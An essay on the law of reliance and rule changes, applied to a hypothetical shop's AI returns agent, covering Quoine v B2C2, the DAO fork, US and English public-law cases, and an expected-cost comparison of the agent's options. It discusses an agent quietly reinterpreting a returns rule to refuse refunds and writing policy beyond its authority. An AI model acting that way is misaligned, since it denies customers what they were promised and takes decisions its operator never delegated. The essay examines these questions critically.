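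At 6.15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine to report a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and took back the bitcoin, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine's terms stated that once the exchange had filled an order, "such an action is irreversible". Quoine argued that this bound only its users, and that the contract contained an unwritten exception for abnormal prices. The Singapore Court of Appeal rejected both arguments because the word "irreversible" was unqualified and such an exception would have contradicted it.

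Quoine also pointed to a risk statement, posted on its website four weeks before the trades, which warned that it might cancel a transaction that took effect at an "aberrant value". Although Quoine's terms claimed a right to make changes without notice, the court held that a change could not bind users unless they had a reasonable way of knowing that the terms had changed and what the change was. A reader would not have guessed that a general summary of risks contained a new term. The judges added that the statement would not have covered these trades anyway, because both programs had done what their programmers intended.

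If a British court followed that approach, the furniture shop could not exclude made-to-measure chairs by adding a sentence to its page of buying tips. An agent that reinterprets the existing sentence gives customers even less warning, because they have no new text to find.

### Whose knowledge counted

The remaining argument was about mistake. The customers whose accounts paid for the ether never imagined that the exchange would trade at such prices. Four of the five judges classed this as a mistaken assumption about how the exchange would work, not a mistake about the terms. They then considered whether Quoine would have won if the mistake had been about the terms, which depended on what B2C2 knew.

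No human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the majority looked at the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen, from the time he wrote the software until the programs made the contracts. The majority asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. Boonen had thought such trades unlikely, but the trial judge accepted that he chose the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The judge called the programming opportunistic but not sinister. Boonen's email didn't change this, because he sent it after the trades.

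So Quoine had broken its contract. The court rejected B2C2's claim that Quoine held the bitcoin on trust for it, and the amount of damages remained for a later hearing. The trial judge had already refused to order Quoine to return the bitcoin, because its price had risen so much that returning it would have caused Quoine substantial hardship.

Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew what was happening that night would have thought. Any trader would have seen a serious error at once, as Boonen did the next morning. Mance thought it unconscionable to keep a windfall of perhaps millions of dollars from such an error. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote, and people who use them don't agree to accept whatever a malfunction produces.

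The majority found his test artificial because the traders had chosen a system in which nobody would review a deal before it became binding, and they had not bargained for a right to review it afterwards. A judge who imagined a human looking over each trade would give them a safeguard they had chosen to do without.

Mance wanted the trades to be voidable, meaning that a court could cancel them, rather than void from the start, partly so that a court could protect people who had relied on them. B2C2's software had already sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Neither side argued that these sales should prevent the reversal, but Mance accepted that a court should protect innocent buyers in such a case.

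The majority's result is easier to defend than its test. Quoine wrote the irreversibility clause, caused the breakdown and could have included a clear right to cancel. But the test assumes that a program's behaviour reveals what its programmer had in mind. The judges limited the test to deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

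The law may need to consider what a shopping agent works out, as well as what people know. Suppose a man asks his agent to find twelve chairs for a party at the lowest possible cost. The agent reads the furniture shop's whole site, works out that the manager forgot about made-to-measure goods, orders twelve chairs and schedules their return for the following Monday. The man knows nothing about the mistake, and the model's developers have never heard of the shop. If only human knowledge counts, he is an innocent buyer, although his software chose the shop because of the shop's mistake. Businesses could then profit from mistakes by leaving their agents to find them. Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik similarly worried that, under the trial decision in *Quoine*, traders who used algorithms might escape the law of mistake altogether.

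Mance's test deals with this case better, because a court would ask what a reasonable person would have understood if he knew what the agent knew. The test would be harder to apply to the shop's page than to the trades, because nobody sensible pays 250 times the market rate, but a shop might well accept returns on made-to-measure chairs.

### When a community undid its own code

In 2016 the users of Ethereum, another cryptocurrency network, reversed a transaction that was supposed to be irreversible under its rules, and they did so without a court. The DAO was an investment fund that ran on Ethereum and followed its own published code. According to the AI Incident Database, someone exploited a flaw in that code on 17 June and drained about 3.6 million ether, roughly a third of the fund. The code allowed the withdrawal, although the fund's investors had plainly never intended it.

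Ethereum's developers couldn't cancel the transaction the way Quoine had. The Ethereum Blog's *Critical update re DAO vulnerability* (2016) proposed a software change to stop the attacker from withdrawing the ether, and asked the people who ran the network to install it if they agreed. That plan fell through, and Fortune (2016) reported that the community eventually chose a more drastic change that rewrote the ledger to take the money back.

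A delay built into the fund kept the attacker from spending the ether for 28 days, according to AI Incident Database records, so the community could reverse the theft before the money reached anyone else. The three thousand bitcoin in *Quoine* had no such delay, and B2C2's software began selling them almost immediately.

Some users objected that investors in The DAO were lobbying for a change that would benefit themselves. These users kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic, where the thief still had holdings that Fortune valued at around $7 million that September. So each side kept the version it preferred, which a shop and a customer arguing over one refund can't do.

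### What the chair buyers knew

Planning to use a generous rule doesn't count against a buyer unless she knows that the shop didn't mean to make the offer. The designer who orders two chairs so that her client can return one is doing what the page invites customers to do. Boonen also stood to gain if his fallback price ever took effect, and the court did not hold that against him.

Suspicion is harder to judge. A buyer may find it odd that a shop takes back chairs cut to size, and still reasonably conclude that it does so to win customers. Donovan had seen similar cars priced thousands of dollars higher, yet the trial court found that he didn't know about the error. If a suspicious buyer asks the agent and it confirms the refund, her reliance becomes much more reasonable. But a court may treat her as though she knew about the mistake if she avoids asking because she fears the answer.

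The shop would have to prove what a buyer knew, as Quoine tried and failed to do. A large order wouldn't be enough, since a hotel might place one honestly. A message to a friend saying "they forgot to exclude these, order before they notice" would be much better evidence.

| What the buyer knew | Example | Does the shop's wording bind it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaware | She reads "any item", takes it at face value and orders a chair | Very probably. She can claim £150 under the contract, or perhaps only £35 if she has to rely on section 90 |
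| Suspicious | She thinks the policy is surprisingly generous but orders without asking | Probably, unless she deliberately avoided finding out |
| Exploiting the wording | She learns that the manager forgot about these chairs, and orders twelve for a party so that she can return them on Monday | Probably not through estoppel, because her reliance isn't reasonable. A contract claim might survive if a court decides that the manager's mistake wasn't about a term |

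## How do public bodies change a reading that people have relied on?

Contract law and estoppel determine whether the shop must pay a buyer after its agent reads a rule differently. Public law also regulates how the change is made. Tax offices, regulators and health authorities often reinterpret their own rules after people have planned around the old reading for years, and courts have had to decide what the authorities owe those people.

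This law doesn't bind private shops, so it is only an analogy in the chair buyers' case. It applies directly when the operator is a public body, such as a benefits office that answers questions through a chatbot.

### Admitting the change

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) enforces a ban on indecent language on American television. For years it largely tolerated a single swear word used as an exclamation. After the singer Bono swore at the Golden Globe Awards, the FCC announced in 2004 that a single use could be indecent. It then applied this reading to two awards shows that Fox had broadcast in 2002 and 2003.

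American courts can set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009), the majority upheld the FCC's new policy and explained what an agency must do when it changes course. The agency must show that it knows it is changing position. It needs good reasons for the new policy, but it doesn't have to show they are better than the reasons for the old one. It must explain itself more fully if the new policy contradicts earlier findings of fact, or if the old one led to serious reliance. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2009) noted that Justice Kennedy and the four dissenters agreed on a stricter requirement, that the agency explain why it now rejects the considerations behind its earlier policy.

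The returns agent would probably fail the first requirement, because it refuses a chair by citing the rule as if the rule had always excluded chairs. It may have no record of having changed position, since it may not retain earlier conversations and a newly installed model has had none. The shop would have to give the agent its past decisions before the agent could acknowledge departing from them.

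The FCC did not fine anyone for these broadcasts. In the Golden Globes case it accepted that "existing precedent would have permitted this broadcast". When the Fox dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 2012, the broadcasters still won, because the FCC had not given them fair notice of the new reading. The Court noted that an indecency finding could damage a broadcaster's reputation and count against it later. A shop could do similar harm by refunding a chair but marking the buyer's account for abuse of the returns policy.

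### How much reliance counts

American law exempts car dealers' salesmen and mechanics from overtime pay. In 1978 the Department of Labor advised that the exemption also covered service advisors, who sell repairs, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Encino Motorcars, LLC v. Navarro* (2016). In 2011 the Department issued a regulation saying that it did not. Dealers had designed service advisors' pay around the exemption, and the change exposed them to claims for back pay.

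In *Encino Motorcars, LLC v. Navarro* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court held that courts could not defer to the Department of Labor's regulation because the Department had not given the explanation that decades of reliance called for. The Court did not decide what the overtime exemption meant. When the case came back in 2018, a majority held that service advisors were exempt, contrary to the regulation.

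*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), another Supreme Court decision, concerned people who had relied on a programme that officials described as temporary, whereas the dealers had relied on advice with no end date. The programme, Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), let some people who had entered the country unlawfully as children apply for two years' protection from deportation and permission to work. About 700,000 people received it. The Department of Homeland Security ended the programme in 2017, after the Attorney General advised that it was unlawful.

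The government argued that nobody could rely on DACA because the original memorandum said it conferred no rights. The recipients replied that they had enrolled in degree courses, started businesses and bought homes. The Court accepted that the memorandum's limits might weaken their case, but held that the Department had to consider that question itself before acting. The Department should have asked whether people had relied on DACA and how significantly, then weighed that reliance against its reasons for ending the programme. It should also have considered winding DACA down in a way that gave people time to adjust.

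Many shops write "we may change this policy at any time" on their returns page. If a shop had the same duty as the Department, that line might reduce the weight of a buyer's reliance, but the shop would still have to consider it.

*Interrogation of Regents and Administrative Reliance Interests* (2026) criticizes the duty, arguing that the DACA decision and later lower-court cases have allowed a more searching and potentially activist form of review. The decision also widened the range of people whose reliance gets attention. Vester (2025) examines what the decision means for regulatory beneficiaries, the people a rule helps, as opposed to the businesses it restricts. The chair buyers resemble these beneficiaries, while the car dealers in *Encino* were a regulated industry defending an exemption.

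However, an agency can satisfy the duty by carefully describing what people stand to lose, and still decide that its new policy matters more.

### What doesn't count as a change

The Supreme Court's latest decision on the subject named these rules the change-in-position doctrine. Wildermuth (2026) calls the doctrine new, but Reed Shaw traces it back decades in *The Change-in-Position Doctrine After Centro de Trabajadores (D.C. Cir.)*, published in Notice & Comment.

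In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2025), two makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids complained that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had misled them. Its guidance had suggested that a company without a clinical trial might win approval with other rigorous evidence. The makers submitted a review of the scientific literature, and one added a customer survey. The FDA rejected both applications.

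The Court unanimously found that the FDA had not changed its position on evidence, because it had never committed to accepting any particular kind. The makers also believed that the FDA would be tougher on cartridge products than on theirs, but the Court held that a belief about how an agency will use its discretion is not serious reliance. It did not decide whether the doctrine applies to positions an agency has taken only in nonbinding guidance.

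"Any item may be returned" is a much firmer commitment than anything in the FDA's guidance. "We try to be flexible about returns" would be closer to the guidance, and a customer who expected a refund because the agent had been lenient with others would have a weaker claim.

The FDA did go back on one assurance. It had called companies' marketing plans "critical", then did not read these makers' plans "for the sake of efficiency". By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the FDA no longer disputed that this was an error, but argued that reading the plans would have made no difference. The Court sent that question back to the lower court. A returns agent would make a similar mistake if it asked forty buyers why their chairs were unsuitable, then refused them all without reading the replies.

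### Twelve years of the same answer

A dispute over American tax credits for clean energy involved a reading that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had repeated for years. Some credits depend on when a project begins construction. From 2013 the IRS accepted that a developer had begun if it either started significant physical work or spent 5% of the project's total cost. In July 2025 Congress ended two of these credits for wind and solar projects that began construction after 4 July 2026, unless they were in service by the end of 2027. The IRS then withdrew the 5% option for wind projects and for all but small solar ones.

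On 6 June 2026, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found the new notice arbitrary and cancelled it in *Oregon Environmental Council v. Internal Revenue Service* (2026). According to a passage of the ruling quoted in the National Law Review, the IRS could not avoid explaining the change by arguing that developers' reliance was not "serious". Steptoe's *District Court Vacates IRS Notice Restricting Clean Energy Tax Credit Eligibility* notes that the judge repeatedly returned to the IRS's decade of consistent guidance.

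Cancelling a bad reinterpretation doesn't immediately restore people's confidence in the old reading. The ruling came only 28 days before the deadline, and Utility Dive reported that the law firm Foley advised developers not to rely on the restored option because an appeal might succeed.

An agency may not have to explain why it changed its reading of a law if the law leaves it no choice. In February 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., considered an agreement that let the IRS give taxpayers' addresses to immigration enforcement. The challengers said the IRS had changed its interpretation of a statute without adequate explanation. The court found the statute clearly allowed the disclosure, so it would be "a useless formality" to demand reasons for adopting the correct reading. Shaw, whose organisation supports the doctrine, argues that this exception is narrow. It doesn't cover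 choices the law leaves to an agency, including how to treat people who relied on the old reading.

A shop could seldom use this exception, because it wrote the returns rule and can choose to honour the generous reading. The clearest case in which it could would be a change that consumer law requires. If the agent had been refusing lamps returned within the 14-day cancellation period, it would have to start refunding them, however well it could explain its earlier refusals.

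### Learning the rule from the refusal

A chair buyer might first hear of the new reading when she asks for her £150. *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012) concerned a similar surprise for a whole industry. Drug companies employ sales representatives to encourage doctors to prescribe their products. For decades the companies had treated these representatives as outside salesmen, who are exempt from overtime pay, and the Department of Labor had taken no action. In 2009 the Department argued, in a brief it filed in a lawsuit between other parties, that the exemption did not apply because the representatives didn't complete any sales.

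Courts then usually deferred to an agency's interpretation of its own regulations. The Supreme Court refused to defer here because the companies could have faced enormous liability for what they had done before the Department announced its view. The Court called this unfair surprise, since a company can't be expected to guess an agency's interpretation before the agency publishes it.

The Court read the exemption for itself and decided by five votes to four that the representatives were outside salesmen. Because the Department had unfairly surprised the companies, the Court gave its view no special weight, but the surprise was not why the companies won. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) the Court kept unfair surprise as one of the limits on deference to agencies.

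The nearest private equivalent is a term that makes the shop's interpretation of its own policy final. Such a term should carry the least weight when the customer learns of the interpretation only when the shop refuses their request. A court would then interpret "any item" for itself, as the chair buyers want.

### Punishing people who followed advice

Courts are stricter when a government punishes someone for doing what its officials said was allowed. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), a state commission investigating communism led witnesses to believe they could refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. But an Ohio statute gave witnesses immunity and so removed that right. Ohio then convicted them of contempt for refusing. The Supreme Court overturned the convictions of those the commission had misled, and compared the state's conduct to entrapment.

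*Cox v. Louisiana* (1965) also involved an unclear rule. A minister named Elton Cox led about 2,000 students in a protest against segregation in Baton Rouge. State law banned demonstrations "near" a courthouse. The police chief told the protesters to stay on the far side of the street, about 100 feet from the courthouse steps. Louisiana convicted Cox of demonstrating near the courthouse. The Supreme Court held that "near" left officials on the spot some room to decide what distance the law covered. Once they had allowed the protest across the street, the state couldn't punish Cox for holding it there.

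This principle applies easily to an operator's AI. If the agent told a buyer in April that she could return her chair, the shop shouldn't charge her a penalty in May for trying, or close her account. It helps her less in getting the £150, because she wants the shop to pay her, whereas Cox only wanted the state not to punish him.

### A home for life

English courts sometimes make a public body keep its promises under the doctrine of legitimate expectation. The leading case is *R v North and East Devon Health Authority, ex parte Coughlan* (1999). In 1993 the health authority moved Pamela Coughlan, who was severely disabled, and a few other patients to a new residential unit, Mardon House, and assured them that they could live there for as long as they chose. Five years later it decided to close the unit because it had become too expensive.

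The Court of Appeal distinguished three kinds of case:

| What the public body did | What it must do now | What the court checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adopted a policy and later changed it | Take the old policy into account | Whether the decision was irrational |
| Led people to expect a say before it decided | Consult them, unless there is an overriding reason not to | Whether the procedure was fair |
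| Promised a particular benefit | Keep the promise, unless a strong enough public interest justifies breaking it | Whether breaking it would be so unfair that it amounts to an abuse of power |

Under the second heading, a person can get a hearing and still lose the benefit. Coughlan's case fell under the third. The promise mattered a great deal to her, the authority had made it to only a few people, and keeping it would cost the authority only money. The judges held that closing Mardon House would be an abuse of power.

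This goes further than the American duty to weigh reliance, because English courts themselves judge whether the reason for breaking the promise is good enough. They also don't always require a person to have acted on the promise, though her case is stronger if she did.

Some of the chair buyers' cases look more like Coughlan than others. The agent told one buyer that she could return her order. That is a specific promise to an identifiable person, and keeping it would cost the shop only money. The returns page is addressed to the whole public, so it resembles a general policy, which a public body can change more freely. The difference matters much less in contract law, because each buyer paid while the page was up.

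### When the official was wrong

Governments usually escape liability when an official simply misstates the law. In *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984), a non-profit home health care provider asked the insurance company that handled its Medicare claims whether Medicare would also pay salaries that a separate federal grant already covered. A manager at the insurer said several times that it would. The manager was wrong, and the government asked for about $71,000 back.

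The Supreme Court ruled for the government. The provider had lost no money it was entitled to, and it had been able to use money it should never have received. Its reliance was also unreasonable, because it had accepted oral advice from an intermediary with no power to make policy. The Court expected a business that took public money to know the rules or get a definite answer from the agency in charge.

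Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder with a disability pension, was a more sympathetic claimant. He wanted to earn extra money as a school bus driver without losing his pension, so he asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn. The staff told him the limit from a law that Congress had already changed, and gave him an out-of-date form. He followed their advice, earned too much and lost six months of pension, worth $3,993.

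In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the Supreme Court held that Charles Richmond could not recover the disability benefits he had lost by relying on a government employee's mistaken advice. Under the US Constitution, money may leave the Treasury only as Congress has provided by law. If a clerk's mistake could entitle someone to a payment, clerks could in effect spend money against Congress's wishes. The Court also feared a large number of claims, and thought agencies might respond by giving the public less advice.

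The constitutional reason doesn't apply to the furniture shop. Congress wrote the pension rule and the Navy's staff misdescribed it, whereas the shop wrote its own rule and would pay refunds with its own money. A closer private parallel is the furniture site that deducts refunds from what it pays independent workshops, because the workshops, like Congress, never agreed to let the agent spend their money.

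The worry about advice is more relevant. If every wrong answer cost the operator money, it might tell its agent to say only "please read our policy". Customers would then lose a quick way to check an unclear rule before they buy.

Richmond's case would support a benefits office in the United States that used a chatbot. If the chatbot misstated an earnings limit, a pensioner who relied on it would probably lose the payment, even though Jake Moffatt recovered money from Air Canada after its chatbot misinformed him.

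### Choosing a date

Public bodies have several ways to adopt a new reading without ruining existing plans. The cases above include an example of each.

| Tool | Public example | Whom it would protect at the shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | The FCC's announcement in 2004 | Buyers who haven't ordered yet |
| Prospective change | No FCC fines for broadcasts that its precedents allowed | Buyers who have already acted, if the shop chooses the right date |
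| Transition period | The FDA's delay of two to three years while e-cigarette makers applied for approval | The interior designer, who has quoted a price but not ordered |
| Exemption of past cases | No approval needed for tobacco products sold in the US before 15 February 2007 | The forty chair buyers |

"Prospective" is ambiguous when a transaction takes weeks. If a reading changes on 1 June, either the old or the new reading could apply to a buyer who orders in May and asks for a refund in June.

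Congress faced the same problem with clean energy tax credits. The early credits required developers to finish a project by a certain date, which some found hard to plan for because construction takes years. Congress later switched to the date construction began, which a developer can control. By the same reasoning, the shop should go by the date of the order, since that is when the buyer commits her money.

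An exemption for past orders doesn't help the designer, who relied on the page when she gave her client a fixed quote. She needs a transition period. If the shop sells ten of these chairs a week and buyers return a fifth of them, honouring the old reading for two more weeks would cost it 20 × 0.2 × £150 = £600 in refunds, a tenth of the £6,000 at stake with the forty buyers.

But a published deadline can attract people who want to exploit it. If the announcement tripled sales and buyers returned half of the chairs, the same two weeks would cost the shop 60 × 0.5 × £150 = £4,500. President Trump had a similar concern about the energy credits, and ordered the Treasury to prevent the "artificial acceleration or manipulation of eligibility". One group that commented on the IRS's plans thought this concern was unfounded, but suggested extra reporting and audits instead of changing the rule. The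 shop could likewise keep the transition period but limit it to customers who already had a quote.

### What an operator's AI lacks

An operator can use all four tools without help from a court or legislature. Its agent can help by reading the date on an order and messaging known buyers, but it needs the operator's permission to promise anyone two more weeks of refunds.

Agencies often learn who has relied on a rule by inviting comments before they change it. Developers and investors told the Treasury about twelve years of planning that officials might otherwise have overlooked. A shop could find people like the designer the same way, by posting the proposed change where they will see it.

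Courts also hold an agency to the reasons it gave when it acted. Under *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), which the U.S. Supreme Court discussed in the e-cigarette case, an agency can't defend its decision with an argument its lawyers thought of later. A shop could copy part of this by having its agent record its reason before refusing a refund. That would avoid the shifting after-the-fact explanations Hoffman warns about. But the recorded reason may not be what produced the refusal, and nobody outside the shop has a general right to inspect it.

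Judges also presume that officials have acted properly. In the e-cigarette case, an internal FDA memorandum had called the lack of a long-term study or clinical trial a "fatal flaw". The FDA said it had not relied on the memorandum, and the Court accepted this because the makers had no strong evidence of bad faith. An AI agent has not earned that presumption. But the shop can give its agent the same chair and the same rule a hundred times and count the refusals, which no court can do with an official.

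The largest difference is in the remedy. When the judge cancelled the IRS notice, the old reading came back for every developer, including those who had never sued. A chair buyer who wins in the small claims court gets her £150, but the agent can keep refusing the other thirty-nine buyers.

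## What should a model do when it finds the gap after people have relied?

A court corrects the agent's decision only for a buyer who sues, so most of the forty chair buyers will probably end up with whatever the agent gives them. Suppose the agent notices the gap when the forty chairs are in the warehouse, the returns page still promises a refund on "any item", and the manager has never mentioned made-to-measure goods. The agent thinks the manager probably wouldn't want to refund the chairs.

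No published proposal covers this situation. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It surveys ways to build AI systems that obey legal rules, interpret instructions with legal methods and borrow legal structures such as agency, but it doesn't discuss customers who have relied on an operator's rule. Any ranking of the agent's options is therefore an inference from contract law, public law and proposals written for other purposes.

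### Five responses

| Response | Who bears the loss | Authority the agent needs | What drafters learn | What customers learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep to the words | The shop, until someone changes the page | The rule as written | Reread old rules when the stock changes | They can plan by the page |
| Apply the purpose to everyone | The buyers | Permission to refuse what the rule grants | Careless wording costs them nothing | They must guess what the shop wants |
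| Honour past orders, apply the purpose to new ones | The shop, for orders already placed | Power to change the page and set a date | A mistake costs money only once | The page on the day of the order counts |
| Pause and ask the manager | Both sides a little, then whomever the manager chooses | Permission to hold refunds, and a way to reach the manager | They can decide after seeing the bill | A refund may need someone's approval |
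| Apply the purpose and pay reliance losses | The shop, but less than with a refund | Power to settle claims | They can buy their way out of a promise | They should keep proof of what else they would have bought |

Following the rule as written requires the least new authority, because the manager has already approved refunds on any item. A spending limit may still stop the agent partway through the forty. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allows no exceptions to an agreed limit, even when exceeding it seems to be in the user's interest.

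If the agent excluded chairs from new orders, it would be writing shop policy and choosing its start date, which few managers would expect from software they installed to process returns. Paying reliance losses would go further still, because the rule doesn't mention £35 and the agent would have to decide what each buyer would have done if she had never seen the page.

The lessons matter because the shop will write more rules and sell to more people. Riedl and Desai explain that agency law spares customers the risk of judging an agent's authority, and an agent that refuses everyone puts that risk back on them. But if a shop can always avoid a £90 loss on a chair by paying £35 for the customer's reliance losses, it has a reason to leave generous wording on its page and break the promise whenever a customer relies on it.

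### What the forty chairs cost

Suppose the shop can resell a returned chair for £60. Each £150 refund then costs it £90, and refunding all forty buyers costs £3,600. The buyers' reliance losses are £35 each, or £1,400 in total. The buyers bear that loss if the agent refuses, and the shop bears it if the agent compensates them. If asking the manager delays every buyer by a day, and that delay costs each of them £2, the total cost is £80.

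The agent doesn't know what the manager wants. Let *p* be the probability that the manager, after hearing all the facts, would choose not to refund these chairs. The expected cost of each response is then:

- Refund now: 3,600*p*
- Refuse now: 1,400
- Pay reliance losses now: 1,400
- Ask, with an answer the next day: 80 + 1,400*p*

A refund counts as a mistake only if the manager would have refused it, so its cost rises with *p*. Refusing costs each buyer £35 whether or not the agent has guessed the manager's wishes correctly, so that cost doesn't depend on *p*. If the agent asks, the buyers lose the £1,400 only if the manager decides against refunds. Honouring past orders costs the same as refunding now, because all forty buyers have already ordered.

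| Agent's confidence that the manager would refuse | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refund now | £720 | £1,800 | £2,880 | £3,420 |
| Refuse now (buyers pay) | £1,400 | £1,400 | £1,400 | £1,400 |
| Pay reliance losses now (shop pays) | £1,400 | £1,400 | £1,400 | £1,400 |
| Ask, answer next day | £360 | £780 | £1,200 | £1,410 |
| Longest wait worth its cost | 5.5 days | 8.75 days | 3.5 days | Under a day |

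If the agent can't ask the manager, refunding is cheapest until its confidence reaches 39%. If it can get an answer the next day, asking is cheapest whenever its confidence is between about 4% and 94%, so it would need to be very sure of what the manager wants to justify acting on its guess to save a day.

Refusing and paying reliance losses always produce the same total loss, because the buyers have already lost the £1,400 and the agent only chooses who bears it. The shop is the better choice to bear it, since it could have reread its own page before it started selling the chairs.

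Unlike a refund, the two responses also require the shop to send the chairs back, a cost the table omits. At £15 per chair, this adds £600 to both, and refunding stays cheapest until the agent is 56% confident. Asking is still worthwhile at confidence levels from 5% to 96%, almost the same range as before.

### When the ranking changes

The manager may not answer the next day. If the chance of a reply is the same each day, the average wait is one day divided by that chance, so a 25% chance means an average of four days. If the agent is 50% confident of the purpose, asking is worth it if the daily chance of a reply is above about 11%, but at 80% confidence the chance has to be above 29%. An agent that is fairly sure of the purpose should therefore stop waiting for an unresponsive manager sooner than one that is unsure.

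The cost of delay matters even more. Two pounds a day is plausible for a buyer whose unwanted chair is sitting in a warehouse. If a day's wait cost each buyer more than about £21, asking would never be the cheapest response, however uncertain the agent was. Waiting would also cost too much for a passenger at an airport with an hour until departure, so the airline's agent has to choose a reading. It should normally choose the one she relied on when she bought her ticket.

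Some mistakes are also easier to reverse than others. Suppose the manager reads the agent's log and overturns any wrong refusals. If every refused buyer still has her chair and hears about the change, refusing costs about as much as asking. But if half of them have already sold their chairs or stopped checking their email, refusing costs £1,050 at 50% confidence, compared with £780 for asking. At that confidence, immediate refunds would cost less than asking only if the shop could later recover more than 57% of its loss from the buyers.

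The biggest change comes from measuring the buyers' loss differently. The sums count £35 a buyer, the amount she lost by relying on the page. But the page promised her £150, so if she sells the chair for £60 after a refusal, she is £90 short. On this measure, refusing costs the buyers £3,600. Paying them £35 each moves £1,400 of that loss to the shop and leaves them £2,200 short. Refunding now costs 3,600*p*, which is never more than the total cost of refusing or of paying £35 each. Asking costs £80 more than refunding, so the agent should refund the buyers without asking.

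The case for asking depends on whether the shop already owes the refunds. It very probably owes them to the buyers who read the page and paid, but the agent can't be sure, and £80 is little to spend before committing the shop to £3,600. The agent could sensibly ask the manager one question about all forty chairs and tell the buyers that the decision is still open. If the manager doesn't answer within a few days, the agent could follow the written rule, since that is the only decision the manager has made. The agent has much more reason to wait for instructions about the interior designer, who has no contract with the shop.

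### How far to trust the agent's confidence

All these thresholds assume that the agent's confidence is reliable. A model's 80% confidence about what the manager wants may instead reflect what most managers want. Kolt, citing DeMott, notes that agents can misread instructions because they see them from a different perspective than the principal. The returns agent sees the cost of each refund, but the manager may care more about the reviews that forty angry customers would leave.

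*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) gives another reason for caution. The researchers concluded that models apply multiple rules inconsistently. They gave models a simplified set of 57 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec and asked whether a conversation broke any of them. They then compared that answer with the model's answers about individual rules, collected both in the same reply and in separate calls, and repeated every call five times.

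A shop can check its agent the same way, by asking about the returns rule alone, then with the rest of its policies in view, and repeating both questions several times. If the answers vary, the agent should treat its confidence as close to 50%, the level at which asking is worth the longest wait. The shop learns less from consistent answers, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

### What the sums leave out

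The £3,600 is a transfer between the shop and the buyers, not waste. When the shop refunds a chair, it loses £90 and the buyer gains about as much, assuming either could sell the chair for £60. Apart from shipping costs and delay, the shop and the buyers together are no poorer if the agent refunds than if it refuses. The sums therefore measure losses that fall on the wrong people, and calculating them requires first judging who those people are.

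They also leave out customers who have not bought anything yet. Suppose the shop sells 100 lamps and other stock items a week, and customers pay £2 more for each because they believe its returns page. If news of the refusals destroyed that belief, the shop would lose £200 a week. Paying reliance losses instead of refunds saves it £2,200, which would be gone after 11 weeks. These figures are invented, and customers may never hear about the refusals. But a shop that depends on repeat customers could easily lose more by refusing the refunds than by paying them.

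New orders also keep arriving while the page stays up. If the shop sells ten chairs a week and takes back two, honouring the page's wording costs it £180 a week after resale. An agent that refunds the forty without telling anyone would let that cost build up for months. The agent should report the gap even when it has no doubt that the shop must pay.

The sums also leave out the designer, because the agent doesn't know she exists. The forty buyers may want different things, too. One may be happy to keep her chair and take £35, while another may need the £150 for a replacement. The manager could offer them the choice, and the shop would save £55 each time a buyer took the £35, not counting the cost of sending the chair back.

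### Looking at earlier decisions

Past decisions could make an agent's readings of rules more consistent, and several legal scholars have suggested that AI systems should use them. *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) argues that people can't write instructions for every situation an AI might meet, just as the parties to a contract can't foresee everything that might happen. Lawyers have developed ways to apply incomplete texts to new facts, and Nay wanted AI systems to learn from these methods.

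Kolt and colleagues apply this idea to an AI whose system prompt tells it only to "respect privacy" and whose user asks it to work out who is behind some anonymous social media accounts. They would have the AI look for similar earlier cases, consider what the phrase was meant to achieve, and justify its reading.

That requires a collection of cases. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes how a team at the University of Washington, with funding from OpenAI, began to build one. The team took legal questions from Reddit and existing case studies and showed legal experts several possible AI replies to each. The experts explained which reply they preferred and which facts would change their minds, such as that many of a game's players were children. A language model then varied those facts to create new cases, and members of the public judged the AI's replies to them. The team had not yet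 used the collection to train a model.

A shop's cases would vary facts such as the date of the order, whether the buyer asked first, and whether she still has the chair. These cases could supply something the rule lacks. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought that people who make rules for the future suffer from "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". Both applied to the manager, who did not know that the shop would sell made-to-measure chairs and had never decided what to do with them.

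The article also describes Ronald Dworkin's method for judges, which could limit how freely an agent changes its mind. A judge first rejects any interpretation that doesn't fit most of the important earlier decisions. The judge then chooses, from those that remain, the one that shows the law in its best moral light. A reading that excludes made-to-measure chairs from refunds would fail the first step if the agent had already refunded twenty of them, but it might survive if the agent had made only the one refund in the spring.

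The same respect for past decisions can entrench a mistake. If the agent had refused made-to-measure chairs from the day they went on sale, as in the case of the buyer who sold hers to a neighbour for £60, it would find consistent refusals and keep refusing. Hart also accepted that judges can interpret precedents differently. Customers can't plan around decisions they never see, but a shop could publish short, anonymous rulings beside the policy, for example that "any item" has included made-to-measure chairs since March.

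### Logging the reading

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much more elaborate system of records. In its Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), each AI agent would be registered to a person or firm that answers for it. Software would check each act against machine-readable contracts and policies before the agent carried it out, and would record the version of the clause it applied, the result and the time. The record would survive even if the agent existed for only thirty seconds.

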